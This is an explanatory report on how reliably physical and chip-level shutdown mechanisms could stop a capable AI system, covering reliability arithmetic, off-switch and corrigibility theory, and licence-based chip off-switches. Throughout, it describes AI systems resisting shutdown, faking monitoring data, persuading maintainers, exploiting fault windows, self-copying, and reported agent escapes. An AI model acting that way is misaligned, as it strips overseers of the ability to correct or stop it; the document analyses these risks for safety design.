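# Can physical shutdown mechanisms stay reliable against a capable AI system?

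## What a physical shutdown mechanism is and what makes one reliable

A physical shutdown mechanism is a device that stops a machine by cutting its power or by blocking, in hardware, a function it needs to run. Examples include the red emergency-stop button on a factory saw and the interlock that cuts off a microwave oven when someone opens the door. Refineries and chemical plants have larger versions, called safety instrumented systems, which halt a process when sensors detect a hazardous condition. *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites these industrial systems as a precedent for stopping AI. The term "kill switch" is broader than "physical shutdown mechanism" because it also covers software commands and network blocks. According to DW, the US bill that followed a break-in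 by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would have companies disable or throttle technical processes rather than throw a physical switch.

The common suggestion to pull the plug works well for a capable AI system at a single known site, because its servers need electricity. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He called doing the same on a global scale almost impossible. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), large systems run across many machines, so there is no single plug to pull.

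A power cut would be most useful in a case between those extremes. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, describes this case as a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, with no developer able to stop the software. Even then, stopping the system would take more than a working shutdown mechanism.

### One shutdown in five steps

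Suppose an AI agent on a few racks in a data centre starts breaking into other companies' computers. Stopping it with hardware takes five steps. Someone or something notices the break-ins (detect). A person, or a rule written in advance, determines that the agent must stop (decide). The order reaches the shutdown device (signal), which removes the power or blocks the function (cut off). Then somebody checks that the agent has stopped and is not still running on another machine (confirm).

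A perfect switch fixes only the cut-off, which may do little to improve the chance of a successful shutdown. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the other four steps works nine times in ten, given that the steps before it worked. Shutdown then succeeds in about 66 cases out of 100 with a perfect switch, and in about 65 with a switch that fails once in a hundred uses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of failure modes, similarly notes that a physical shutdown can interrupt a known component and still leave open whether anyone has detected the danger, whether other instances are running and whether anyone has the authority to intervene.

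Recent experience with software stops suggests that detecting a problem can take much of the time. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, until a week afterwards. A faster switch would not have helped during that week. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly describes faster shutdown mechanisms as perhaps "a minor palliative" for sudden gains in capability.

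Deciding takes time too, because the evidence is usually incomplete and a false alarm is expensive. After the breach, OpenAI adopted a rule that its teams must pause the training run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to an earlier Fortune report (2026). Making a pause the default shortens the debate, but people are still involved in the decision.

The stop signal was one of the things that went wrong when an OpenAI agent got online on 20 September 2026. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent first succeeded in contacting an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop that the company expected did not happen, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A circuit breaker that opens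 in a tenth of a second would have saved none of that time unless the order had reached it sooner. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central software system that halts model output within 35 seconds, but that figure also excludes the time needed to detect a problem and decide to intervene.

People most easily forget to confirm that a shutdown worked, because a server that is off looks like proof that it did. In an earlier episode, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, OpenAI's staff spotted an escape and cleaned up the compromised system, but two days later the agents broke out again without anyone noticing. Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to settle in advance how they will verify an intervention, where the incident originates, how to halt it with the least disruption, and who has technical control of the switch. The company that built the AI may not have that control.

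### Fail-safe designs, dead man's switches and tamper devices

Designers of shutdown mechanisms have to choose what happens when the mechanism breaks. A fail-safe mechanism goes to the stopped state when it loses power, a signal or a part. Fire doors in office corridors often work this way. An electromagnet holds the door open, and the door swings shut when the current fails. A battery-powered smoke alarm is not fail-safe. It is silent when the battery is flat, but also when there is no fire, so the fault can go unnoticed for months. Many alarms therefore chirp as the battery runs down and have a test button. The industrial equivalent of pressing that button is a proof test, a periodic test meant to reveal faults that don't show in normal operation.

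A dead man's switch stops a machine unless someone keeps holding or resetting it. A lawnmower's engine, for example, stops when the operator releases the bar on the handle. But a held bar proves only that something is pressing it, so a vigilance device requires the operator to respond again at intervals. Some cars with automatic steering periodically prompt the driver to touch the wheel, and the car slows down if the driver doesn't.

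Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described to Hall a dead man's switch for data-centre chips, in which a chip stops operating unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. Nobody has to send a stop order, and a severed line halts the chip, whereas with an ordinary remote switch a severed line would prevent the shutdown. But someone still has to detect the danger and decide to withhold the next message. If the authorities are deceived by screens that look normal, they will keep sending the messages and the chip will keep running.

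Other features deal with people who open the case. Tamper response is hardware that detects intrusion and reacts, usually by erasing its secrets. A shop's card terminal, for example, wipes its encryption keys if someone pries it open. Tamper evidence doesn't prevent interference but shows afterwards that it happened, like the foil seal under the cap of a medicine bottle. A seal is useful only if someone inspects it often enough. If an inspector looks at a sealed power switch once a month, someone can disable it on the second day and the machine can run without protection for four weeks before anyone finds the broken seal. Tamper response triggers without an inspector, but it can also trigger by mistake and ruin a device that nobody has touched.

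### Stopping when asked, and not stopping otherwise

"Reliable" has two meanings for a shutdown mechanism, and they conflict. First, the mechanism should stop the machine on a demand, which is when someone or something needs the mechanism to act. Engineers measure this by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the mechanism does not work when needed. Second, the mechanism should leave the machine alone the rest of the time. An unneeded shutdown is called a spurious trip.

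Wiring two circuit breakers to cut power more reliably can also make them cut it by mistake more often. Suppose each breaker fails on one demand in a hundred and trips spuriously once a year, and their faults are unrelated. If either breaker alone can cut the power, the machine keeps running only when both fail, which happens on one demand in 10,000, but there are two spurious trips a year. If both breakers must open to cut the power, spurious trips are very rare because both would have to misfire together. However, the machine then keeps running whenever either breaker fails, which happens on about one demand in fifty, or about two hundred times as often as with the first arrangement.

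A fail-safe design stops the machine whenever a wire breaks or a signal is lost, even if the fault is harmless. OpenAI made this choice in software when it built Control Room to halt model output if Control Room itself goes down. The harm from an unnecessary stop depends on what the machine does. Stopping a research run wastes money, while stopping a system that a hospital depends on may hurt someone. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes whether important functions depend on the system, and whether independent fallbacks are available, among the factors that determine whether people can intervene at all.

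Spurious trips also make a shutdown mechanism less likely to work when it is needed, because an operator who has lost several days' work to false alarms has a reason to disable it. Operators have this motive even without false alarms. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are against using a kill switch even where building one is trivial, because shutting down carries competitive and operational costs.

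### Four sources of failure

Safety engineers usually use "bypass" to mean an override of a safety function, normally a deliberate one, and "dangerous failure" to mean a random fault that stops the function from working. In a broader sense that covers both, a bypass is any state in which the machine runs when the mechanism should have stopped it, or in which the mechanism has become ineffective. Such a state can arise in four ways, and a fix for one may not work for another.

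The most familiar cause of failure is chance, as when a contact welds shut or a sensor stops working. Spare parts help, as the two breakers show, so long as the faults are unrelated. But a flooded room can disable both breakers, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Neglect degrades a shutdown mechanism more slowly. Staff skip a proof test, a technician fits the wrong part, and everyone gets used to a warning light that has been on for months. The result is maintenance drift, a gradual loss of function that nobody intended. Adding spare parts does not fix it, because the same staff neglect the spares.

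Some people deliberately interfere with the mechanism because it takes up their time or costs them money, or because they want the machine to run for other reasons. They have keys and passwords, and often a plausible excuse.

The AI system itself is the newest source of failure, and the failures it causes can't be estimated in the same way as those caused by chance or neglect. If a breaker is out of order for one week each year, a shutdown needed at a random time would meet the fault about 2 per cent of the time. If the AI system can find out which week it is and choose when to misbehave, the figure may approach 100 per cent, even with the same breaker and maintenance record. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates accidental from adversarial loss of control because the two call for different responses. Colgan and colleagues argue that an adversarial system would aim for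 several failures at once: developers may be unwilling or unable to act, their monitoring and credentials may be turned against them, and people may not agree in time that control is gone. In ordinary engineering, this combination would be extraordinarily bad luck.

This source also overlaps with the others. If a system persuades a technician to postpone a test, for example, the delay looks like ordinary neglect in the maintenance log.

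### What makes an AI system "capable"

For shutdown purposes, a capable AI system is one that can act alone for long periods, find software flaws and influence people. These abilities, and whether the system can run as copies in several places, matter more than raw intelligence.

An AI system that is good at finding software flaws most threatens the signal, because most orders to stop travel through computers. It also threatens detection and confirmation. Colgan and colleagues point out that a system could feed its operators false monitoring data so that nobody realizes anything is wrong. Some models have already shown this skill, as Stan recounts: in July 2026, several OpenAI models got around their controls and breached Hugging Face. The skill is least useful against the cut-off itself, at least where a person pulls a lever that opens a contact with no software in between. This is the best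 argument for putting the last part of a shutdown into hardware.

Colgan and colleagues list persuasion, deception and coercion as ways a system could influence the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. Persuasion can also undo the advantage of a hand-pulled lever, which contains no software but still needs someone willing to pull it.

If an AI system has copied itself to other sites, shutting down one site will not stop it, and operators cannot confirm that every copy is off. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues note that the places that could host a copy are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced the original. They consider pulling the plug unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. A physical shutdown mechanism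 has its best chance before the system has spread beyond its original site, so its reliability depends heavily on early detection.

### The evidence that exists

Evidence on whether such mechanisms stay reliable comes from several fields. Reliability theory can be used to predict how often devices fail through chance and missed tests, and decision theory to work out when a system would have reason to resist shutdown. Chip designers have published plans for processors that stop computing without a usage licence, which is a signed permission that expires. Human attackers have tested tamper-responsive hardware in laboratories. Researchers have also tested whether AI systems interfere with shutdown, mostly where the shutdown is a software command. Railways have long experience of vigilance devices, accident investigators have examined standby systems that did not work when needed, and workers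 have reported in surveys how often they disable safety devices. Data centres have kept running after losing grid power.

Each of these covers some of the five steps and some of the four sources of failure. None directly tests a hardware shutdown against a capable AI system that had both the means and a reason to prevent it. Axios reported in September 2026 that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

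## What theory predicts about failure and about resistance to shutdown

Reliability theory predicts how often a shutdown device will fail when someone needs it. Refineries and chemical plants mostly need this theory, because their equipment doesn't try to avoid being shut down. A capable AI system might, so assessing its shutdown device also requires decision theory, which predicts when a machine would gain by disabling the device.

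### How often a tested device fails

In IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts, the measure of a rarely used shutdown device is its average probability of failure on demand (PFD). Lundteigen and Rausand derive a short formula for it in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

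Take a circuit breaker that develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per hour. A hidden fault keeps the breaker from opening and remains until the next proof test or the next demand. Just after a successful test, the chance that the breaker is faulty is zero. The chance then grows almost in proportion to time, and reaches about λτ just before the next test, τ hours later. A quantity that climbs steadily from zero to λτ has an average of half that:

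average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ / 2

Suppose the breaker develops one hidden fault per million hours, or about one in 114 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so with annual tests the average probability that the breaker fails when needed is 0.00876 / 2, or about 0.0044. That is about one demand in 230. If staff test the same breaker only every five years, the probability rises to about 0.022, or one demand in 46. The increase comes entirely from the longer test interval, which is why missed tests recur in accident reports.

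The figure of 0.0044 is also the fraction of time the breaker is out of order, or an average of 38 hours a year. In most years the breaker has no fault, but when an annual test does find one, the breaker has been out of order for six months on average.

A shutdown system usually has a sensor, a logic unit that determines whether to trip, and a breaker or valve. The shutdown fails if any one of them fails, so their failure probabilities add. With three parts as reliable as this breaker, the system would fail on about 1.3 per cent of demands.

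The formula assumes that a test finds every fault. *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control equipment, gives a version for tests that miss some faults, which then build up over the device's service life. If an annual test catches nine faults in ten and the breaker stays in service for 20 years, the average probability of failure on demand rises from 0.0044 to about 0.013. Tests can easily miss faults. For example, a test that sends the trip signal but never lets the breaker open can't reveal a welded contact.

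### Adding a second device, or a third

If either of two breakers can cut the power, a shutdown fails only when both are faulty. If their faults are unrelated, the average probability of this is (λτ)² / 3, where λ is each breaker's failure rate and τ is the time between tests. With annual tests, that is about 0.00003. This is somewhat higher than the square of the single-breaker average, 0.0044, because staff test both breakers on the same day, so both are most likely to be faulty at the same time, just before the next test.

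Common-cause failures, such as those from a bad batch of parts, make the pair less reliable than that. Engineers often allow for them by assuming that a fixed share of all failures, called beta, hits every device at once. If beta is 10 per cent, the pair's figure becomes

(0.9 × 0.00876)² / 3 + (0.1 × 0.00876) / 2 ≈ 0.00046

Adding the second breaker then makes the system about ten times as reliable, whereas it would be about 170 times as reliable if the faults were unrelated. Common causes account for about 95 per cent of the remaining risk of failure. A third identical breaker would reduce the figure only to 0.00044, so money is better spent on using different kinds of device.

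Adding devices also affects spurious trips, as the two breakers in the previous section showed. A common compromise is to install three devices and stop the machine when any two signal for a shutdown, so that one faulty device can't prevent a shutdown or cause one with a false signal. The table compares the arrangements when devices are tested annually. Its figures for spurious trips are based on illustrative assumptions that each device gives one false signal a year, that staff clear it within a day, and that false signals are unrelated.

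| Arrangement | Missed stops, unrelated faults | Missed stops, 10% common cause | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 1 a year |
| Either of two | 0.00003 | 0.00046 | 2 a year |
| Both of two | 0.0088 | 0.0083 | 1 in about 180 years |
| Any two of three | 0.00008 | 0.00050 | 1 in about 60 years |

If faults were unrelated, two-of-three voting would miss three times as many stops as an arrangement in which either of two devices can act. When common causes of failure are included, the two arrangements miss nearly the same number, and voting still removes almost all the spurious trips, which makes it attractive for an expensive AI cluster. Common causes can also produce false signals. If a tenth of the false signals came from, say, voltage dips that upset all three devices, there would be a spurious trip about once a decade.

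### Where the arithmetic ends

All these figures depend on the assumption that demands are unrelated to the condition of the device. For example, a pipe is no more likely to burst when the breaker has failed. Lundteigen and Rausand note that the probability of failure on demand doesn't depend on how often demands occur, since it is the fraction of time the device is out of order.

An opponent that can detect hidden faults and wait needs only one. For the single breaker with annual tests, the chance of at least one hidden fault in five years is about 4 per cent, ten times the chance that the breaker fails on a random demand. More frequent tests hardly change the 4 per cent, because tests find faults but don't prevent them. With weekly tests, though, a fault would last only three or four days on average, which leaves an opponent much less time to notice and use it. A second breaker helps more.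 If 10 per cent of faults have a common cause that disables both breakers, the chance that both are out of order at some point in the five years is about 0.5 per cent.

A fault hidden from the staff may also be hidden from the AI system. Repairs are easier for it to spot, because people schedule them and write about them. Repairs can also cause a greater loss of protection than hidden faults do. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, staff disconnect a pair of devices for a month whenever either needs repair, and the plant keeps running. Repairs then account for about 57 times as much of the pair's downtime as hidden faults do. If the plant stops during repairs, it never runs unprotected because of them. For an AI system, that would mean halting the computers while anyone works on their breaker, which would lose computing time.

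Failure rates do not apply when an opponent can cause the outage. Engineers estimate λ by counting failures among many similar devices, and nobody has such a count for sabotage by AI systems. The 10 per cent figure for common causes is also unreliable here, because a software flaw in one networked breaker is probably present in an identical one. The calculation still covers failures from chance and neglect, so it gives a rough lower limit on the probability of failure. How far the true probability exceeds that limit depends partly on whether the AI system would try to interfere.

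### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would allow this. A machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist, because it can complete hardly any task after a shutdown. As Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". (In this literature, words like "prefer" describe how a machine chooses and imply nothing about feelings.)

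In the game, a robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

Suppose the robot estimates that the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human never makes mistakes, the human will allow the plan only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does better with a working off switch than without one, because the human can use it to stop harmful plans.

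Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability p. Waiting yields +10 with probability 0.6(1 − p) and −10 with probability 0.4p, so its expected value is 6 − 10p. This is more than 2, the expected value of acting without waiting, only if p is below 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that leans towards acting gains by waiting only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of its plan would therefore override a human who is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time.

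Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a faultless human: waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Their model of human error is gentler than a constant p, since their human errs mostly when little is at stake. For a robot whose estimate of the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

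Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C

where S is how steeply the human's approval rises with the plan's value, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty favours waiting and confidence favours acting alone, sometimes for good reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch.

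Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use. The model's inventors also acknowledge that if the robot has other ways of learning what people want, it may do better to disable the switch, learn in those ways, and then decide for itself.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives an example in which asking a human before acting is only slightly better than acting without asking. An assistant is considering booking a hotel for its user, Alice, and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant misheard more than about one answer in eighty, asking would be the worse choice. Neth also argues that a machine may not value information in the way the off-switch game requires. A machine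 that gives extra weight to worst cases can rationally avoid evidence that might mislead it. One that updates its beliefs only approximately, as any real machine must, has no mathematical guarantee that asking is at least as good as acting on its own.

The human may also know less than the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives each side private information and finds that giving either side more can make the machine wait more often or less often. The paper also finds that even when the human is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy sometimes has the assisting machine avoid shutdown. This is a concern for large AI systems, because their operators can't check most of what the systems have read or done.

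Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an off switch with lightning, and the comparison is useful for hardware. The robot gains from the switch because a press gives it information about its plan. A random stop, such as a lightning strike, gives it none, so waiting for one is never better than the best alternative. A spurious breaker trip is equally uninformative. It annoys the operators and, in this model, also removes the machine's incentive to leave the breaker connected.

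### Corrigibility, or a machine that accepts correction

The off-switch game concerns a machine with the right goal, which is to serve the human. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) sought a method that would still work if the programmers had got the goal wrong. They doubted that uncertainty would be enough. A system built to maximize people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more. It would try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

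The 2015 paper "Corrigibility" defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such a system tolerates shutdown, doesn't manipulate its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and ensures that any new systems it builds are corrigible too. To see whether this is achievable, the paper studies a machine with a shutdown button and a separate reward for shutting down when someone presses it.

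The machine's behavior is sensitive to the size of that reward. Suppose its task is worth 10, there is an even chance that someone will press the button, and the machine can give up 1 unit of task value to block the button. If the reward for shutting down is 3, leaving the button alone is worth 6.5 and blocking it is worth 9, so the machine blocks it. If the reward is 15, leaving the button alone is worth 12.5 but getting someone to press it is worth 15, so the machine might do something harmful to provoke a shutdown. In this example the machine leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 8 and 10, and that range shrinks towards exactly 10 as blocking requires giving up less task value.

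A fixed reward for shutting down would soon stop matching the value of carrying on, which changes as the task goes well or badly. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method, based on work by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, that keeps adjusting the shutdown reward to match what the machine could expect if nobody pressed the button. They proved that such a machine would not give up anything to change the chance that someone presses the button.

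Suppose a machine's reward is adjusted so that, if its shutdown button is pressed, it gets the reward it would have expected with the button unpressed. The machine will then give up nothing to keep the button working. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery obey the button. It may even press the button itself. For example, say it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 from the toss. It can also build a small arm that presses the button on tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the adjusted reward gives the machine 10 on tails too. It therefore expects 10 with the arm instead of 5 without it, and builds the arm.

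An indifferent machine like this would neither attack a breaker nor maintain it. If it scheduled a data centre's maintenance, it would have no reason to accept a proof test that reduced output at all. A corrigible machine would report the faults it noticed, acting as a sort of continuous proof test. If it reported nine in ten hidden faults as soon as they occurred, the breaker's average probability of failure would fall from 0.0044 to about 0.0004.

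Soares and colleagues are wary of relying on restraint because they think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". They compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. This is good advice for designing a system's goals, but they had no design that met all their requirements, so operators still need to be able to cut the power to a system whose goals are flawed.

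### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, asked which assumptions lead to interference with the button, and proved three theorems that cover a wider class of machines. In the basic situation a machine can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The first theorem has six conditions:

- The machine's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
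- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- Its preferences don't run in circles.
- It favours a higher chance of an outcome it prefers.
- It doesn't mind probability shifting between outcomes it ranks equally.
- It cares about the results of tampering with the button, and has no objection to tampering as such.

A machine that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome where it keeps running, and to get the button pressed if it prefers the outcome where it shuts down.

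This would be harmless if most machines had no preference either way, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful machines with complete preferences usually have one. A machine's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal, so that the smallest improvement to one would make it the preferred option. For example, suppose a machine that discovers facts can have a short or a long working life, with anywhere from 0 to 5 discoveries in it. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the machine's preferences are complete and it prefers more discoveries to fewer within each length, it must prefer one life to the other in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

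According to Thornley's third theorem, the more patient a machine is, the more it will give up to control its shutdown button. A useful machine must be patient enough to give up something now for more later. In Thornley's example, a machine prefers learning 101 facts tomorrow to learning 50 today. It will then also give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from learning 101 tomorrow. Making a breaker harder to reach or disable may therefore not be enough to deter a system with a long and valuable task ahead of it.

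### Replies to the theorems

The theorems show that people can be sure a machine will leave the shutdown button alone only if it breaks at least one of the theorems' conditions. They don't show that real AI systems meet those conditions. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the tampering condition fails in the cases that matter most.

Thorstad gives the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog wants to eat it but drops it when told to. A machine might likewise prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop once someone asks. A shutdown request is evidence that something may be going badly wrong, so it should change what the machine expects from carrying on. A machine that cares about people's wishes also won't be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must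 also assume that the machine is badly confused about human wishes or cares very little about them, and must defend that assumption.

Thornley anticipated part of this. Developers can train a machine to dislike tampering, but they can't yet tell whether it dislikes tampering in general or only the kinds they penalized. They also can't tell how strong the aversion is, so an unusually attractive opportunity might outweigh it.

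The two positions are compatible. The theorems alone don't show that a real system would resist, and nobody can yet verify that it wouldn't. The lack of verification matters more to someone deciding whether to install a breaker, because the breaker is there in case the training didn't work.

Other theorems count the goals a system might have learned. As Thorstad recounts, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) assumed that a trained machine is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, and constructed new situations in which most such goals favour staying on. Thorstad rejects the assumption, since a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that we can infer little about how a system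 will behave from what would happen under most rearrangements of its values. These objections seem right to the extent that training carries over to new situations. Tests of current models, some of which have resisted shutdown until they got clearer instructions, don't settle how far it does.

Other researchers accept the theorems and look for a condition that a machine could be built to violate. Thornley favours incomplete preferences. A machine with such preferences would not prefer a longer life to a shorter one, or the reverse, however good or bad either was. Thorstad describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents in grid worlds to choose at random between lengths of life and to perform well within each. The agents came close to the best possible score on both. Thorstad objects that such an agent picks at random even when a longer life would let it achieve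 far more. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises a different worry, that incomplete preferences tend to become complete. If the approach did work in large systems, a breaker would mainly have to withstand random faults and poor maintenance, and the figure of 0.0044 would be about right.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at other tasks could outweigh it. One danger of absolute priorities, which Soares and colleagues warned about, is that a machine told to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

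*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) goes further and proposes machines whose goal is to shut down. If such a machine escaped human control, it would switch itself off rather than harm anyone. The off switch should then be within the machine's reach, which reverses the usual advice about hardware. A machine that couldn't reach it might manipulate people into pressing it, as Soares and colleagues feared, although *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious.

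A physical switch matters most when nobody can assume that the AI system is willing to shut down. In that situation, the switch's failure rate is also least useful for predicting whether it will work, because the outcome depends on whether the system can reach the switch, learn when it is out of order, or influence the people who maintain it.

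## Proposed off-switches built into AI chips

One way to keep an off switch out of an AI system's reach is to build it into the chips that run the system. Engineers have published several such designs since 2024, most of which rely on expiring usage licences. Hardly any exist outside papers and simulations, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning about how they could fail.

### Thousands of small switches on one chip

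Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes an AI chip with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, scattered across it. Each block controls a simple piece of logic that the chip needs, such as an adder or a junction that sends data left or right. The block lets this logic work only while it holds a usage allowance, which it can't top up by itself. The process has five steps:

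1. When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero, so the chip can't do useful work.
2. Each block generates a one-time random number (a nonce), and the chip's owner sends it to an outside authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds a set amount to its allowance.
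5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

Petrie chose this dead man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The one-time number stops owners from reusing an old licence. The block also holds no secret for an attacker to steal, because it needs only a public key to check a signature, and the manufacturer wires that key permanently into the circuit.

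An old licence would work again only if a block happened to repeat an earlier number. The numbers are 128 bits long, and Petrie puts the chance of a repeat at about 1 in 10²⁵, assuming 36 trillion past licences. But that count is ten times too high. Petrie's figures are 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with each block using two licences a day for five years, which gives 3.65 trillion licences and a chance nearer 1 in 10²⁶, still negligible.

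The blocks would take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, and the random-number generator adds fewer than a hundred gates. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's widely used H100 AI chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough, because smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to withstand electrical interference and avoid leaking information through their power use. Even if this made each block four times as large, 10,000 of them would fill 2 per cent of the chip. The extra design work may be a bigger obstacle than the space.

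### Why more blocks could favour the defender

Attackers usually have the advantage in computer security because they need only one attack to succeed, while the defender has to stop every attack. Petrie argues that thousands of blocks reverse this, because an attacker would have to defeat nearly all of them, without damaging the logic around them, to use a locked chip. If an attacker has a 99% chance of defeating each block, the chance of defeating all of 1,000 blocks is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The attacker also has to start again on the next chip.

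This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently, but identical blocks share any flaw in their design. If the design has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a flaw that unlocks every block at once, the attacker's chance of success is at least 1 in 100, however many blocks there are. The same common-cause problem limits the value of a second identical breaker, and the remedy in both cases is to vary the design. Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use different signature methods, some would use a counter instead of random numbers, and some would use a long secret shared with the authoriser instead of cryptography.

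The blocks must also cover the whole chip. If a route has no block, an owner could rewrite programs to use only that route, so Petrie wants auditors to check the layout. Auditors would also take apart a sample of finished chips to look for backdoors that a designer or factory had added. Ansari considers such sabotage the more serious threat from governments. Altering thousands of chips one at a time is impractical even for a state, but a single backdoor in the design would be in every chip made from it.

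Having thousands of blocks doesn't protect the signing keys, because all the blocks rely on the same few. Someone who stole the keys could license every chip, and destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable every chip. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches, which would make the keys safer.

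More blocks also make accidental shutdowns more likely. Suppose each block has a one-in-a-million chance per year of failing in the halted state. A chip with 10,000 blocks would then have about a 1 per cent chance per year of failing, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year. Petrie expects that standard chip-making techniques can control this risk. A chip that could work around a few failed blocks would be more reliable, but attackers would also have fewer blocks to defeat.

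The opposite fault, a block that never halts, is harder to notice. Each renewal shows that the chip accepts a licence, but not that it would stop without one. Because the allowance is zero at power-on, staff can easily run a proof test by restarting a chip and checking whether it computes before its first licence arrives. The blocks could still decay between restarts, and operators of a busy data centre have little reason to restart chips often.

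### How long a refused chip keeps running

If the authoriser refuses to renew a chip's licence, the chip can keep running until it uses up its current allowance. If each licence is enough for 24 hours at full speed, the chip could run for up to 24 more hours at that speed, or 12 on average if the decision to refuse comes at a random time. The allowance counts operations, not hours, so a chip running at half speed lasts twice as long. OpenAI took about two and a half hours after an alert to stop the agent that got online in September 2026, and refusing to renew a day-long licence would probably have taken longer.

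Cutting the power would stop the chips before their licensed allowance ran out. A chip's allowance returns to zero when it loses power, so the chips would need new licences to run again even if someone restored the electricity.

Shorter licences stop chips sooner once renewals are withheld, but they also make network faults more disruptive. With a 15-minute allowance, a one-hour fault would idle a cluster of 100,000 chips for at least 45 minutes, wasting at least 75,000 chip-hours. If the chips had a 24-hour allowance and renewed it a few hours early, the same fault would not interrupt them. Petrie suggests that licences could last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. That is reasonable for stolen chips, because a thief gains little from a few more days of computing, but an AI system that is breaking into other computers could do a lot of harm in that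 time.

### Licences in firmware

Embedded blocks require a new chip. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) had earlier proposed a quicker version that uses firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip's basic functions. Each licence names one chip, has a higher serial number than the last one and permits a certain number of clock cycles. The paper's example licence permits 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.4 billion cycles a second would use up in about eight days.

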